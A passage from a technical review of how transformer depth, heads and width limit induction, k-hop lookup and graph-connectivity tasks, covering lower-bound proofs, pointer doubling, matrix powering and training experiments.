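Alice has to round her numbers, because an exact real number could contain unlimited information. The proof assumes that the transformer uses p bits of precision, meaning that rounding its vectors to p bits would not change its answers. Sanford and colleagues show that if Alice rounds to 3p bits of precision, Bob's error is at most $2^{-p}$, which is small enough. Her message for one head then takes at most Cmp bits, where C is a constant, and for h heads it takes Chmp bits. Since no message shorter than k bits can work,

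$$C\,h\,m\,p \;\geq\; k = \frac{n-1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h\,m\,p \;\geq\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

By the theorem, any one-layer transformer that solves the induction task on sequences of length n over a three-symbol alphabet must have hmp = Ω(n), where h is the number of heads, m is the embedding dimension, and p is the number of bits of precision. This means the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n.

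The proof allows queries, keys and values to be any functions of a token and its position, and it allows any function after the attention step, so a larger MLP can't get around the bound. A second layer can, because after the first layer the vector at each of Alice's positions may include the token just before it, which belongs to Bob. Alice can then no longer compute her part of the second layer's sums without knowing where Bob put his "?".

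### Large, but not impossible

With two layers, Sanford and colleagues note, a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension are enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to log n. (The alphabet must have no more than n symbols.) The proof does not give a value for C, but a rough count of the bits in Alice's message suggests a figure of about 5, which gives these sizes:

| Sequence length | One layer: hmp must be at least | Two layers: log₂ n |
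|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,001 | 100,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000,001 | 100,000,000 | 30 |

The last column leaves out a constant factor, so the two columns are best compared by how fast they grow. Making the sequence a thousand times longer makes the one-layer minimum a thousand times larger, but adds only ten times the omitted constant to the precision that two layers need. This is why Sanford and colleagues call the one-layer size exponentially larger.

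One layer can solve the task if it is wide enough to gather the whole sequence at one position and its MLP is large enough to do the lookup. The bound also applies only to models that are right on every sequence of length n, so it doesn't contradict the 55% that Bietti and colleagues measured or rule out a small one-layer model that is right on most of the sequences it usually receives.

The bound also doesn't explain the failures that Okpekpe and Orvieto observed. A token from a vocabulary of 8,192 carries 13 bits, so their longest sequences, with 512 tokens, carry at most 6,656 bits. A vector of width 2,048 at 16 bits per entry can hold 32,768 bits. By this count, a single position in their widest model could hold the entire sequence, so an argument about the size of Alice's message can't rule the model out. The failures must have another cause. The MLP may have been too small to search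 such a packed vector, or training may never have found the weights. One layer is a poor fit for the task according to both the proof and the experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain the cutoff measured at these sequence lengths.

### Changing the keys moves the cutoff

The two-layer circuit uses its first layer only to add the previous token to each key. If the architecture did this itself, one layer should be enough. Olsson and colleagues tested this with "smeared keys", in which each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

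$$\hat{k}_j = \lambda\, k_j + (1-\lambda)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the key at position 3 of "c a b d a" is the key for "a". A query for "a" matches it directly, and the value there is still "b". The communication argument also fails, as it does with two layers, because the keys at Alice's positions now depend on Bob's tokens.

One-layer models with smeared keys became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did. Models with two or more layers improved earlier in training than they did without smeared keys. This is indirect evidence about the induction task, because Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss fell between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text, and other abilities could contribute to that drop.

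Okpekpe and Orvieto provide a more direct test. They added a one-dimensional convolution, which replaces each vector with a learned mixture of nearby vectors, to different parts of a one-layer transformer:

| One-layer transformer | Pairs recalled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 2% |
| Convolution on queries | 2% |
| Convolution on keys | 99% |
| Convolution on values | 99% |
| Convolution on queries, keys and values | 99% |

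Adding the same kind of component to the queries as to the keys changes nothing, so extra weights alone can't explain the improvement with keys. This fits the communication argument. If the last query also includes the token before it, that token is one of Alice's bits. She can send it to Bob using one extra bit, so the bound barely changes.

The result for values is harder to explain. A head with ordinary keys can find the earlier copy of the current token, but the answer is the token after that copy. A convolution that mixes the copy with only the tokens before it would not include the answer, so either the convolution also includes the next token or the model uses some other method.

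Other researchers have made similar changes. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let each head mix its keys and values with those of the previous token, which adds only four learned numbers per head. They proved that one layer with one head can then perform induction exactly, assuming unlimited precision. In training, an ordinary one-layer model learned the task poorly, while one modified layer and two ordinary layers both learned it perfectly. The modified layer learned much faster than the two ordinary layers, with half as many parameters. Using four ordinary layers instead of two did not speed up learning. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) proves that a single layer with convolutions can solve associative recall, including on sequences longer than those in training.

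In *Momentum Attention*, Maitra (2026) modified a transformer by adding to each query and key a multiple of its difference from the previous one. Maitra reports that this raised a one-layer model's accuracy on associative recall from 1.2% to 83.4%. In a follow-up, *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the keys worked better than changing both (94.9% against 81.1%), while changing only the queries left the model below chance. They point out that such a model does not contradict the lower bound, because it no longer meets the bound's conditions.

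Replacing attention can also lower the cutoff. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that one layer of Mamba, a recurrent model that updates a memory as it reads each token, recalled 99% of the pairs, and 98% without its built-in convolution. The two-layer minimum for induction therefore holds for standard transformers but not for every architecture.

### Choosing between several lags

An ordinary induction head always follows the same rule. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a task in which the model must first work out which rule applies. Each token depends on the token k places earlier, where k is called the lag. The transition probabilities are the same for all sequences, but the lag varies between sequences and is not given to the model. Finding the lag is the hard part, because if it never changed, one head could attend to the token at that distance and the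 output matrix could apply the transition probabilities.

Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, and in the table "b" follows "a", "c" follows "b", and "a" follows "c" with probability 0.9 each, leaving 0.05 for each other token. The possible lags are 1, 2 and 3, and the sequence is "a c b a c b". The last "b" has "c" one place back, "a" two places back and "b" three places back, so its probability is 0.05 under lag 1, 0.90 under lag 2 and 0.05 under lag 3. Lag 2 is the most likely, and the token two places before the next position is "c", so the best prediction is "a".

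D'Angelo and colleagues give a construction that does this in three layers:

1. The first layer computes, at every position, how well each possible lag explains the token there. In the example, the last position's attention weights are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05.
2. The second layer collects this evidence from the whole sequence. Neighbouring positions store scores for different lags in the same part of the vector, so a head that averaged all positions would mix them up. With three lags, each head reads only every third position, and three heads with different starting points cover them all.
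3. The third layer adds up the evidence for each lag and attends to the token at the distance with the highest total. This last head is the selective induction head. The output matrix then converts the copied token into probabilities for the next one.

They trained transformers on sequences of 128 tokens from an alphabet of five and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the true ones. With lags 1, 2 and 3, two-layer models failed in all four head arrangements they tried: one head in each layer, three then one, one then three, and three in each. Three-layer models came close to the best possible predictions, and adding more layers brought no improvement. The largest two-layer model had six heads, one more than the three-layer construction uses, so having too few heads in total seems unlikely to explain the failure.

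With five possible lags, predictions improved as D'Angelo and colleagues added heads to the second layer, until there were five heads, one per lag. Head count has no sudden cutoff here, because a three-layer model with one head per layer can already find the lag. In the construction, that model's single second-layer head reads only every fifth position, so it uses about 25 of the 123 informative transitions in a 128-token sequence. With less evidence, the model makes more mistakes on short sequences.

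In trained models, the first and third layers had nearly the same attention patterns as the construction, but the second layer's patterns differed somewhat. Models with a single second-layer head also predicted better than the one-head construction, so they had found a more efficient way to combine the evidence, but D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret it. For two lags, the researchers found a different construction in which one head does as well as two. The need for one head per lag is therefore specific to one algorithm, and other algorithms can use fewer.

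The evidence for the depth result is also weaker than for ordinary induction. The construction proves that three layers are enough, but only failed training runs suggest that two are too few. Two layers could still be enough, as they turned out to be for higher-order induction, in which the model must match the last k tokens instead of just one. Researchers already knew that three layers with one head each were enough for any k when *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proved that two layers are enough.

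## Chained lookups: each added layer doubles the reach

The induction task takes a single lookup. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies the k-hop task, which chains k lookups so that each answer becomes the next query. The paper shows that four layers are enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, so a long chain needs far fewer layers than lookups.

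### The k-hop task

A hop goes from a position to the one just after the most recent earlier copy of its token. If $X_i$ is the token at position i, then

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1(\text{find}^{k-1}(i))$$

At every position, the model must output the token k hops away, or ⊥ if the chain ends sooner. With k = 1 this is the induction task.

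Take the sequence "d e c d b c a b a" and start from the last position, 9, which holds "a":

1. The previous "a" is at position 7, so the first hop lands on position 8, "b".
2. The previous "b" is at position 5, so the second hop lands on position 6, "c".
3. The previous "c" is at position 3, so the third hop lands on position 4, "d".
4. The previous "d" is at position 1, so the fourth hop lands on position 2, "e".

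The 2-hop answer is "c" and the 4-hop answer is "e". A fifth hop would give ⊥, because no "e" occurs before position 2.

### Pointer doubling

If only the last position followed the chain, it would need two layers for the first hop and one more for each further hop, so k hops would take k + 1 layers. Pointer doubling takes fewer layers because every position follows its own chain at the same time and can use the other positions' results.

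The first two layers are the induction circuit, except that in layer 2 each position copies the position number of its 1-hop target as well as the token there. Later layers use the stored number as a pointer. In layer 3, position 9 attends to its 1-hop target, position 8, which already stores the number of its own 1-hop target, position 6. Position 9 copies that number as its 2-hop target. In layer 4, position 9 attends to position 6, whose 2-hop target is position 2, and copies that number as its 4-hop target.

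| Position | Token | 1-hop target, after layer 2 | 2-hop target, after layer 3 | 4-hop target, after layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | d | 2 | – | – |
| 6 | c | 4 | 2 | – |
| 8 | b | 6 | 4 | – |
| 9 | a | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The other five positions have no targets. Each layer after the second applies the same rule, $\text{find}^{2m}(i) = \text{find}^m(\text{find}^m(i))$, so L layers reach $2^{L-2}$ hops. The depth that is enough for k hops is therefore

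$$L = \lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2$$

The theorem of Sanford and colleagues rounds the logarithm down instead of up. The two formulas agree when k is a power of two, but for 3 hops the published one gives three layers, and three layers of doubling reach only 2 hops. The error is in the proof's step for other values of k, where a head attends to a target half as far away as it should be. With a fourth layer, position 9 can reach its 3-hop target by attending to its 2-hop target, position 6, and reading the 1-hop target stored there, position 4.

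| Hops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with doubling | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Layers at one hop each | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 1,025 |

One head per layer is enough, because each position reads from only one other position at a time. The width can also stay fixed as the sequence grows. To look up position t in a sequence of length N, a head represents positions as points on a circle:

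$$q = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{N},\, \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{N}\right), \qquad k_j = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{N},\, \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{N}\right)$$

The dot product is 1 at position t and smaller everywhere else. For N = 100, the neighbouring positions score 0.998, so the head must multiply all scores by about 2,300 to put 98% of its attention on position t. The gap between these scores shrinks as sequences get longer, so the precision has to grow in proportion to log N.

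Transformers have an advantage over recurrent networks on long chains because recurrent networks cannot use this shortcut. They read from left to right, while the chain runs from right to left. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶. This bound also applies to Mamba, even though one Mamba layer was enough for associative recall.

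### A lower bound that rests on a conjecture

Pointer doubling proves that about log₂ k layers are enough. Sanford and colleagues also argue that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor, but that argument relies on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing.

The conjecture concerns massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, work in rounds. In each round they compute separately and then exchange messages. Sanford and colleagues prove that these machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth if the number of heads times the width is small enough compared with the sequence length.

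They then turn a graph problem into a k-hop problem. The machines receive k edges in an arbitrary order, which form either one ring of k points or two rings of k/2 points each. They write the edges as a token sequence in which two hops cross one edge, so k hops cross k/2 edges. This leads back to the starting point on a small ring but to the opposite side on the large one, so a transformer that solves the k-hop task can tell the two cases apart. According to the conjecture, the machines need at least on the order of log k rounds to do this, so the transformer needs at least on the order of log k layers.

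The bound doesn't specify the constant factor, so it doesn't rule out five layers succeeding at 16 hops. The constant can depend on the task, and a layer can triple the reach on graphs. The bound also applies only when heads times width grows more slowly than k, and k grows no faster than the square root of the sequence length.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves, without relying on a conjecture, that a one-layer model with k heads and no MLP cannot solve the (k + 1)-hop task. The proof encodes k + 1 bits as a hop problem whose answer shows whether the number of 1s is odd, which k heads cannot compute.

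### A chain that doubling cannot shorten

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a lower bound for several layers without relying on an unproven conjecture, but for a different task. In this task, the model composes L functions, and each function after the first takes the previous result and an extra value that appears only at the end of the input.

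For example, suppose the first function gives a person's employer and the second gives the director of a company in a given year. The input lists the directors, then the employers, then a person, then the year. At "Ann works at Acme", the model can attend to Acme's directors, but the year hasn't appeared yet. To prepare the answer in advance, that position would have to store the directors for every year, which takes width. In the k-hop task, by contrast, everything that determines a position's target comes before that position, so each position can compute its part of the chain early.

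Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer transformer with causal masking (each position sees only itself and earlier ones) cannot compose L such functions on inputs of n tokens if

$$H\,d\,p \;\leq\; n^{2^{-4L}}$$

H is the number of heads per layer, d is the width of each head, and p is the precision in bits. With L + 1 layers, a constant number of heads is enough, and the width needs to grow only as a power of log n. A transformer without the mask needs only on the order of log L layers.

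This is an exact cutoff in depth, but only for extremely long inputs. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a million tokens the theorem rules out only models with Hdp below about 1.06, and no real model is that small. The theorem is useful because it shows that two tasks with the same number of steps can need very different depths. A cutoff in depth depends on how many steps the model must do in sequence, which may be far fewer than the steps a person would write down.

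### The sweep

Sanford and colleagues tested whether training finds models of the predicted depth. They trained GPT-2-style transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens. The first token gave the number of hops, k, from 0 to 16, and the rest were drawn from four letters, with no letter appearing twice in a row. The smaller models had four heads per layer and a width of 128, and the larger ones had eight heads and a width of 256. Parameter counts ranged from about 0.4 to 4.8 million. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 32 new sequences per step. The error rate for each k is the share of wrong tokens across 100 test sequences, excluding positions where the answer is ⊥.

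| Layers | Reach with doubling | Reach by the published formula | Largest k learned with small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 31 | 16 (the largest tested) |

The results match the formula that rounds up. The two-layer model got at least 10% of tokens wrong whenever the task needed more than one hop. The three-layer model got at most 1% wrong for one and two hops, but its errors rose quickly after that. The six-layer model's limit is unknown because the test stopped at 16 hops. The models also succeeded at a task that the counting language C-RASP cannot express. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this holds even for one hop over four letters.

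The cutoffs fall where doubling predicts, but they don't confirm the lower bound, because it doesn't apply to models this wide. The whole sequence carries at most 198 bits here, so a single position could hold all of it, as in the widest models trained on associative recall. The chains are also short. A hop in these random sequences goes back three positions on average, so 16 hops cover only about 48 positions. Sanford and colleagues mention that a shallow model might do the work in its MLP, and say they chose a larger width than the task requires because it made training easier.

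In Sanford and colleagues' comparison of widths, doubling both the heads and the width helped about as much as adding a layer, so depth alone doesn't set the cutoff. But a three-layer model of width 256 has three times as many parameters as a four-layer model of width 128. The paper reports one training run per size, so the sweep doesn't show how much the cutoffs vary between seeds.

### Where the heads attend

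To see whether the trained models use pointer doubling, Sanford and colleagues compared each head's attention pattern with the correct targets for each number of hops. They scored each match from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over ten sequences.

If each layer doubles the reach, a head in layer 3 must attend to the 1-hop target to find the 2-hop target, a head in layer 4 must attend to the 2-hop target to find the 4-hop target, and so on. From layer 2 to layer 6, the attended targets should be 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away. In one 16-hop sequence that the researchers examined, heads in the six-layer model attended to targets 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, and a head in layer 1 attended to the previous token. Only layer 5 differs from the prediction. A position three hops away holds at most its own 4-hop target, so this head could supply the 7-hop target but not the 8-hop target that layer 6 uses.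 Another of the layer's four heads may have supplied the 8-hop target.

The four-layer model also fits the prediction when it solves 4 hops. Heads in its second and third layers follow 1-hop targets, and the fourth layer uses 2-hop targets to reach the 4-hop ones. On 16 hops, the same model gets 61% of tokens wrong, compared with 75% for random guessing among four letters. One second-layer head still follows 1-hop targets, but no head in the deeper layers follows any target closely.

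This is good evidence that the successful models compute intermediate targets and that these targets get further away in deeper layers, but it is weaker evidence for the exact algorithm. An attention pattern shows where a head reads, not what it copies or whether the answer depends on it. Ablating the heads that follow 2-hop targets, for example, would test whether the 4-hop answers depend on them, but Sanford and colleagues report no such test.

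A model deep enough for doubling doesn't always learn it. When the researchers trained on only 1,000 sequences, the six-layer model did much better than the four-layer model on 3 hops, but it appeared to look up one hop at a time, in layers 4, 5 and 6. With 3,000 sequences, the models did almost as well as with unlimited data.

### Easy examples make the hard ones learnable

Every model in the sweep was trained on a mix of easy and hard cases, which may have been essential. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a related task that alternates between k lookup tables in the input and k hidden tables that the model must learn during training. They prove that log₂ k + 1 layers with one head each can solve it when k is a power of two, again by doubling.

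They also prove that learning from the hardest cases alone takes data or computation that grows exponentially with k. This applies to any method that learns from averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent. If the training data also includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, in increasing order or all at once, gradient descent can learn the task with data that grows only polynomially.

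This makes a failure on long chains hard to interpret if the model trained only on long chains. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports a run on 32 hops, with sequences of 256 tokens and the same alphabet size of four. A one-layer model answered 47% correctly and a six-layer model 61%. If each added layer doubles the reach, 32 hops require seven layers, so the six-layer model's failure fits the prediction. But the models were not trained on shorter chains, so a seven-layer model might have failed too.

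### When the facts are in the weights

In the k-hop task, the input contains everything the model has to look up, but language models often have to combine facts they learned in training. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models on statements such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. The facts appeared only in training, and the test questions combined them in new ways.

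Here the model seems to take the steps one at a time. Yao and colleagues studied a 12-layer model that answered 4-hop questions. They replaced its residual stream at the last position with the one from another question that differed in a single intermediate person. The replacement had the strongest effect in layer 1 when the first person in the chain differed, in layers 2 and 3 when the second did, and in deeper layers for later people.

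Yao and colleagues conclude that the required depth grows linearly with the number of hops. In a preliminary sweep on a smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, they measured the following test accuracies:

| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

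With a pass mark of 90%, the cutoffs are three, four and five layers, which is one more layer per hop. With the 80% mark that Yao and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, they are three, four and four, which matches the doubling formula. Chains of up to four hops are too short to tell linear from logarithmic growth. The models were also trained on only as much data as a 12-layer model had needed, so the shallower ones may have failed for lack of data.

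Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must be at least k/(8pdH), where d is now the model's full width. Their proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about, and they leave open whether the result holds without this assumption. The bound is also very loose. For their 12-layer model, with width 768, 12 heads per layer and, say, 16 bits of precision, it would require a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops.

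Still, doubling is probably harder here. In the k-hop task, each position has one target, so it needs to store only one pointer. In a question about Jennifer, the relations come before her name. To combine "teacher of the instructor of" in advance, the model would have to find the answer for everyone the question might be about, which means 100 answers instead of one in the larger of the two datasets. The task of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem for the tables in its input by giving each table entry its own position, so the entries can be combined in parallel.

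The amount of training data needed grew much faster than the depth needed. On the larger dataset, with 500 people and 20 relations, a 12-layer model needed 20,000 training questions for 2 hops, 200,000 for 3 hops and 2 million for 4 hops. The main cause was the number of possible combinations of relations, not the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the model learned 4-hop questions from 20,000 training questions.

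Training on 2-hop questions first, then adding 3-hop and finally 4-hop questions, reduced the number of 4-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing all three from the start helped much less, and the model still needed 2 million, although Wang and colleagues' proof covers both training schedules for their own task.

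## Graph connectivity: an exact distance limit and what lies beyond it

Every position in the k-hop task has a single next target, but a node in a graph (a set of nodes with edges between some of them) can have many neighbours. A model that decides whether two nodes are connected therefore has to consider many possible routes. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, studied this task with a simplified transformer in which each layer triples the distance the model can cover. With L layers, it can handle connections at most 3^L edges long. They revised the paper as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026). The paper's main finding about training is that models can fail well inside this limit, because training examples beyond it favour a shortcut.

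### The task and the simplified transformer

The input is an adjacency matrix A, with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes, and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 in every diagonal entry, as if each node had an edge to itself. The model must output a matrix of the same size that shows whether a path connects each pair of nodes. Exact-match accuracy counts a graph as correct only if the model gets every pair right.

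The distance between two connected nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Ye and colleagues define a graph's diameter as the largest distance between any two connected nodes. A graph made of two separate ten-node chains therefore has a diameter of 9.

Their "disentangled" transformer treats each node as a position. Node i starts with row i of the identity matrix I, which says which node it is, and row i of A, which lists its neighbours. Writing all positions together as $h_0 = [I, A]$, each layer computes

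$$h_\ell = \left[\,h_{\ell-1},\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^\top\right) h_{\ell-1}\right]$$

where n is the number of nodes and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A single matrix $W_\ell$ does the work of the query and key matrices, and the values are the vectors themselves. There is no softmax and no MLP. Each layer also appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which makes it easy to see what each layer contributed but doubles the width every time. A three-layer model on 64 nodes ends with a width of 1,024. At the end, the model adds up all the n × n blocks of the final matrix, and a positive entry means "connected".

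### How one layer triples the distance

Suppose W is the identity matrix. The attention scores in the first layer are then $h_0 h_0^\top = I + A^2$, and multiplying them by the values gives (leaving out the factor 1/n)

$$(I + A^2)\,[I, A] = [\,I + A^2,\; A + A^3\,]$$

The highest power is $A^3$ because the layer multiplies three copies of $A$, one each from the queries, the keys and the values. An entry of $A^m$ counts the $m$-step walks between two nodes, where a step may stay in place, so it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most $m$ edges apart.

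On the path 1–2–3–4–5, these are the rows for node 1:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Node 1 attends to node 3 because both have node 2 as a neighbour. It then copies node 3's list of neighbours, which includes node 4. Node 5 is four edges from node 1 and still has a 0, so this one-layer model gets the five-node path wrong.

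A second layer multiplies three copies of $A^3$, which gives $A^9$, and a third layer gives $A^{27}$. Ye and colleagues call this algorithm matrix powering. It reaches farther per layer than pointer doubling because the queries, keys and values all carry information about the graph's edges. The reach of other methods grows at different rates. For example, in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct a $k$-layer transformer ($k \ge 3$) for depth-first search that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges ahead.

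### Why the simplified model can go no further

Ye and colleagues prove that every L-layer disentangled transformer with nonnegative weights gets some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ wrong when the graphs have at least $\tfrac{7}{3}\cdot 3^L + 2$ nodes.

Some models give a positive attention score, in some layer and on some graph, to two nodes that are not connected. Tracing this score backwards shows which parts of the graph produced it. Each positive entry depends on at most three positive entries in the layer before, so the trace involves at most $4 \cdot 3^{L-1}$ nodes. The proof then builds a new graph that keeps the traced nodes and the edges that produced the score, and links enough of the remaining nodes into a chain of $3^L + 1$ edges. The false connection remains because the weights are nonnegative, so nothing can cancel it. For two layers, the false connection takes up to 12 nodes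 and the chain takes 11, which gives the minimum of 23 nodes.

The other models never give such a score. Suppose that after some layer, information about a node has spread at most r edges from it. In the next layer, node i can attend to node k only if both hold information about the same node, so i and k are at most 2r edges apart. Node i then copies what k holds, which concerns nodes at most r edges from k, so information has now spread at most 3r edges. Since r starts at 1, information can spread at most $3^L$ edges in L layers, and the model misses any connected pair further apart.

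Both arguments need nonnegative weights. With negative weights, a later layer might cancel false connections, and the theorem doesn't rule out a model that covers longer distances this way.

### The limit in trained models

Ye and colleagues trained disentangled transformers on random graphs, in which each possible edge is present independently with the same probability. They trained a two-layer model on graphs of 24 nodes (20 according to the paper's appendix) and a three-layer model on graphs of 64 nodes, using a billion graphs for each. The two-layer model was more than 99% accurate on pairs of nodes at each distance up to 9 edges, and the three-layer model at each distance up to 27 edges. Neither model was reliable on pairs farther apart than its limit.

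These cutoffs match the theorem exactly, even though the trained models don't quite meet its conditions. The theorem assumes nonnegative weights, which training did not enforce, and its proof for three layers requires 65 nodes, one more than the graphs had. The measure counts missed connections but not false ones, because any two nodes at a given distance are connected.

There is less evidence for standard transformers. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer model with a width of 512, one head per layer, an MLP and layer normalization, but it used ReLU instead of the softmax. On 20-node graphs, it too became unreliable beyond a distance of 9. They report no such test for a standard three-layer model, and their proof doesn't cover standard models at any depth.

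A standard transformer can avoid the limit if it is wide enough. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that two layers can tell one ring from two, the problem behind the k-hop lower bound, when the width grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The construction again gathers the whole input at one position. The paper also sketches how a fixed number of layers can decide whether any graph is connected, with slightly more width and a small chance of error. Both results assume the MLP can compute any function.

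The 400 entries of a 20-node adjacency matrix fit at a single position in a model of width 512, so insufficient width can't explain the cutoff at 9. As with associative recall, the cause may be a small MLP or training that led the model to matrix powering instead. *Lost in Tokenization* (Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer with only linear attention and linear MLPs can compute polynomials of degree at most $3^L$, a limit that triples with each layer, as the distance limit does. For a related graph problem, the paper leaves open whether realistic, nonlinear transformers face a comparable limit.

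### Failing on two chains

Ye and colleagues found that the models had not learned matrix powering alone, although a cutoff at the predicted distance might suggest that they had. They trained a standard two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.08, and it reached almost perfect exact-match accuracy on new graphs of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other).

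Distance can't explain either failure, because the ends of a ten-node chain are 9 edges apart, which is the limit for two layers, and any two nodes in a clique are neighbours. Ye and colleagues tried many other training settings and added more layers, but every model failed in the same way.

In the training graphs, a model can often guess that two nodes with many neighbours are connected, without finding a path between them. With an edge probability of 0.08, a node has about 1.5 neighbours on average, and much of a random graph of this density tends to form one large connected group. Two nodes with many neighbours probably both belong to it. In two separate cliques, every node has nine neighbours, so the guess is wrong for every pair with one node in each clique.

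### The algorithmic and heuristic parts of the weights

Ye and colleagues show that both methods can exist side by side in the weights of a disentangled transformer. Renumbering the nodes of a graph doesn't change which ones are connected, so they look at models in which renumbering the nodes simply renumbers the output of every layer. With nonnegative weights, this forces each n × n block of W to have the form

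$$a\,I + b\,J$$

where J is a matrix filled with 1s, and a and b are two numbers that can differ between blocks. In the block that compares the neighbour lists of nodes i and k, the attention score is

$$a \times (\text{number of shared neighbours}) + b \times (\text{degree of } i) \times (\text{degree of } k)$$

The degree is the number of neighbours, and because of the 1s on the diagonal, each node counts as its own neighbour. The part with a is the algorithmic part, which carries out matrix powering. The part with b is the heuristic part, which ignores where the edges lead and uses only how many there are. Consider two separate chains, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6:

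| Pair | Connected? | Shared neighbours | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 2 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | no | 0 | 9 |

Here the heuristic part gives its highest score to the unconnected pair. In deeper layers it uses counts of longer walks from each node, which have the same weakness. Ye and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reach the full limit of $3^L$ without false connections only if the heuristic part plays no role.

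Trained models come close to this form without being constrained to it. In a one-layer model trained from random weights on 8-node graphs, W became approximately a combination of I and J blocks. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the sum of the squared weights belonged to each part. For roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, both parts grew. After that, the algorithmic part kept growing while the heuristic part shrank but did not disappear. The two- and three-layer models also ended up close to this form.

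### Why examples beyond the limit strengthen the shortcut

To analyse training, Ye and colleagues convert the score of each pair into a probability p that the two nodes are connected. How the loss changes as the heuristic weight b increases is then proportional to the average, over the training graphs, of

$$\sum_{\text{not connected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\, D_{ij}$$

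Here $D_{ij}$ is how much increasing b raises the score of nodes i and j, and it is never negative. Gradient descent reduces b if the result is positive and increases b if it is negative.

The fraction in front of the connected pairs depends heavily on how well the model already predicts them:

| Predicted probability for a connected pair | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of that pair in the sum | 0.01 | 1 | 99 |

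At the start of training, the model gives low probabilities to nearly all connected pairs, so both parts of the weights grow. The algorithmic part soon raises the probabilities of connected pairs within the limit, and those pairs then have almost no influence on b. Unconnected pairs continue to push b down, while connected pairs beyond the limit push it up because the algorithmic part can't raise their scores. When the model gives every pair a probability of 0.01, one connected pair beyond the limit offsets 99 unconnected pairs with the same $D_{ij}$.

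The outcome depends on the mix of training graphs, because disconnected graphs within the limit weaken the heuristic part and connected graphs beyond the limit strengthen it. Ye and colleagues prove that b must be 0 at the point where training settles if the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones there. That condition depends on the model's predictions as well as the data, so the theorem doesn't give the share of training graphs that must be beyond the limit for the shortcut to take over.

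They tested this by training one-layer models on mixtures with different shares of graphs beyond the limit. A small share did little harm. When the algorithmic part held more than about 90% of the squared weights, the models were still right on every test graph made of two chains. As the share rose further, the heuristic part accounted for more of the weights and accuracy fell.

### Restricting the training graphs

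The analysis suggests leaving out training graphs whose diameter exceeds the limit. When the one-layer model was trained only on 8-node graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic part's share of the weights rose to nearly 100%, and the heuristic part faded away.

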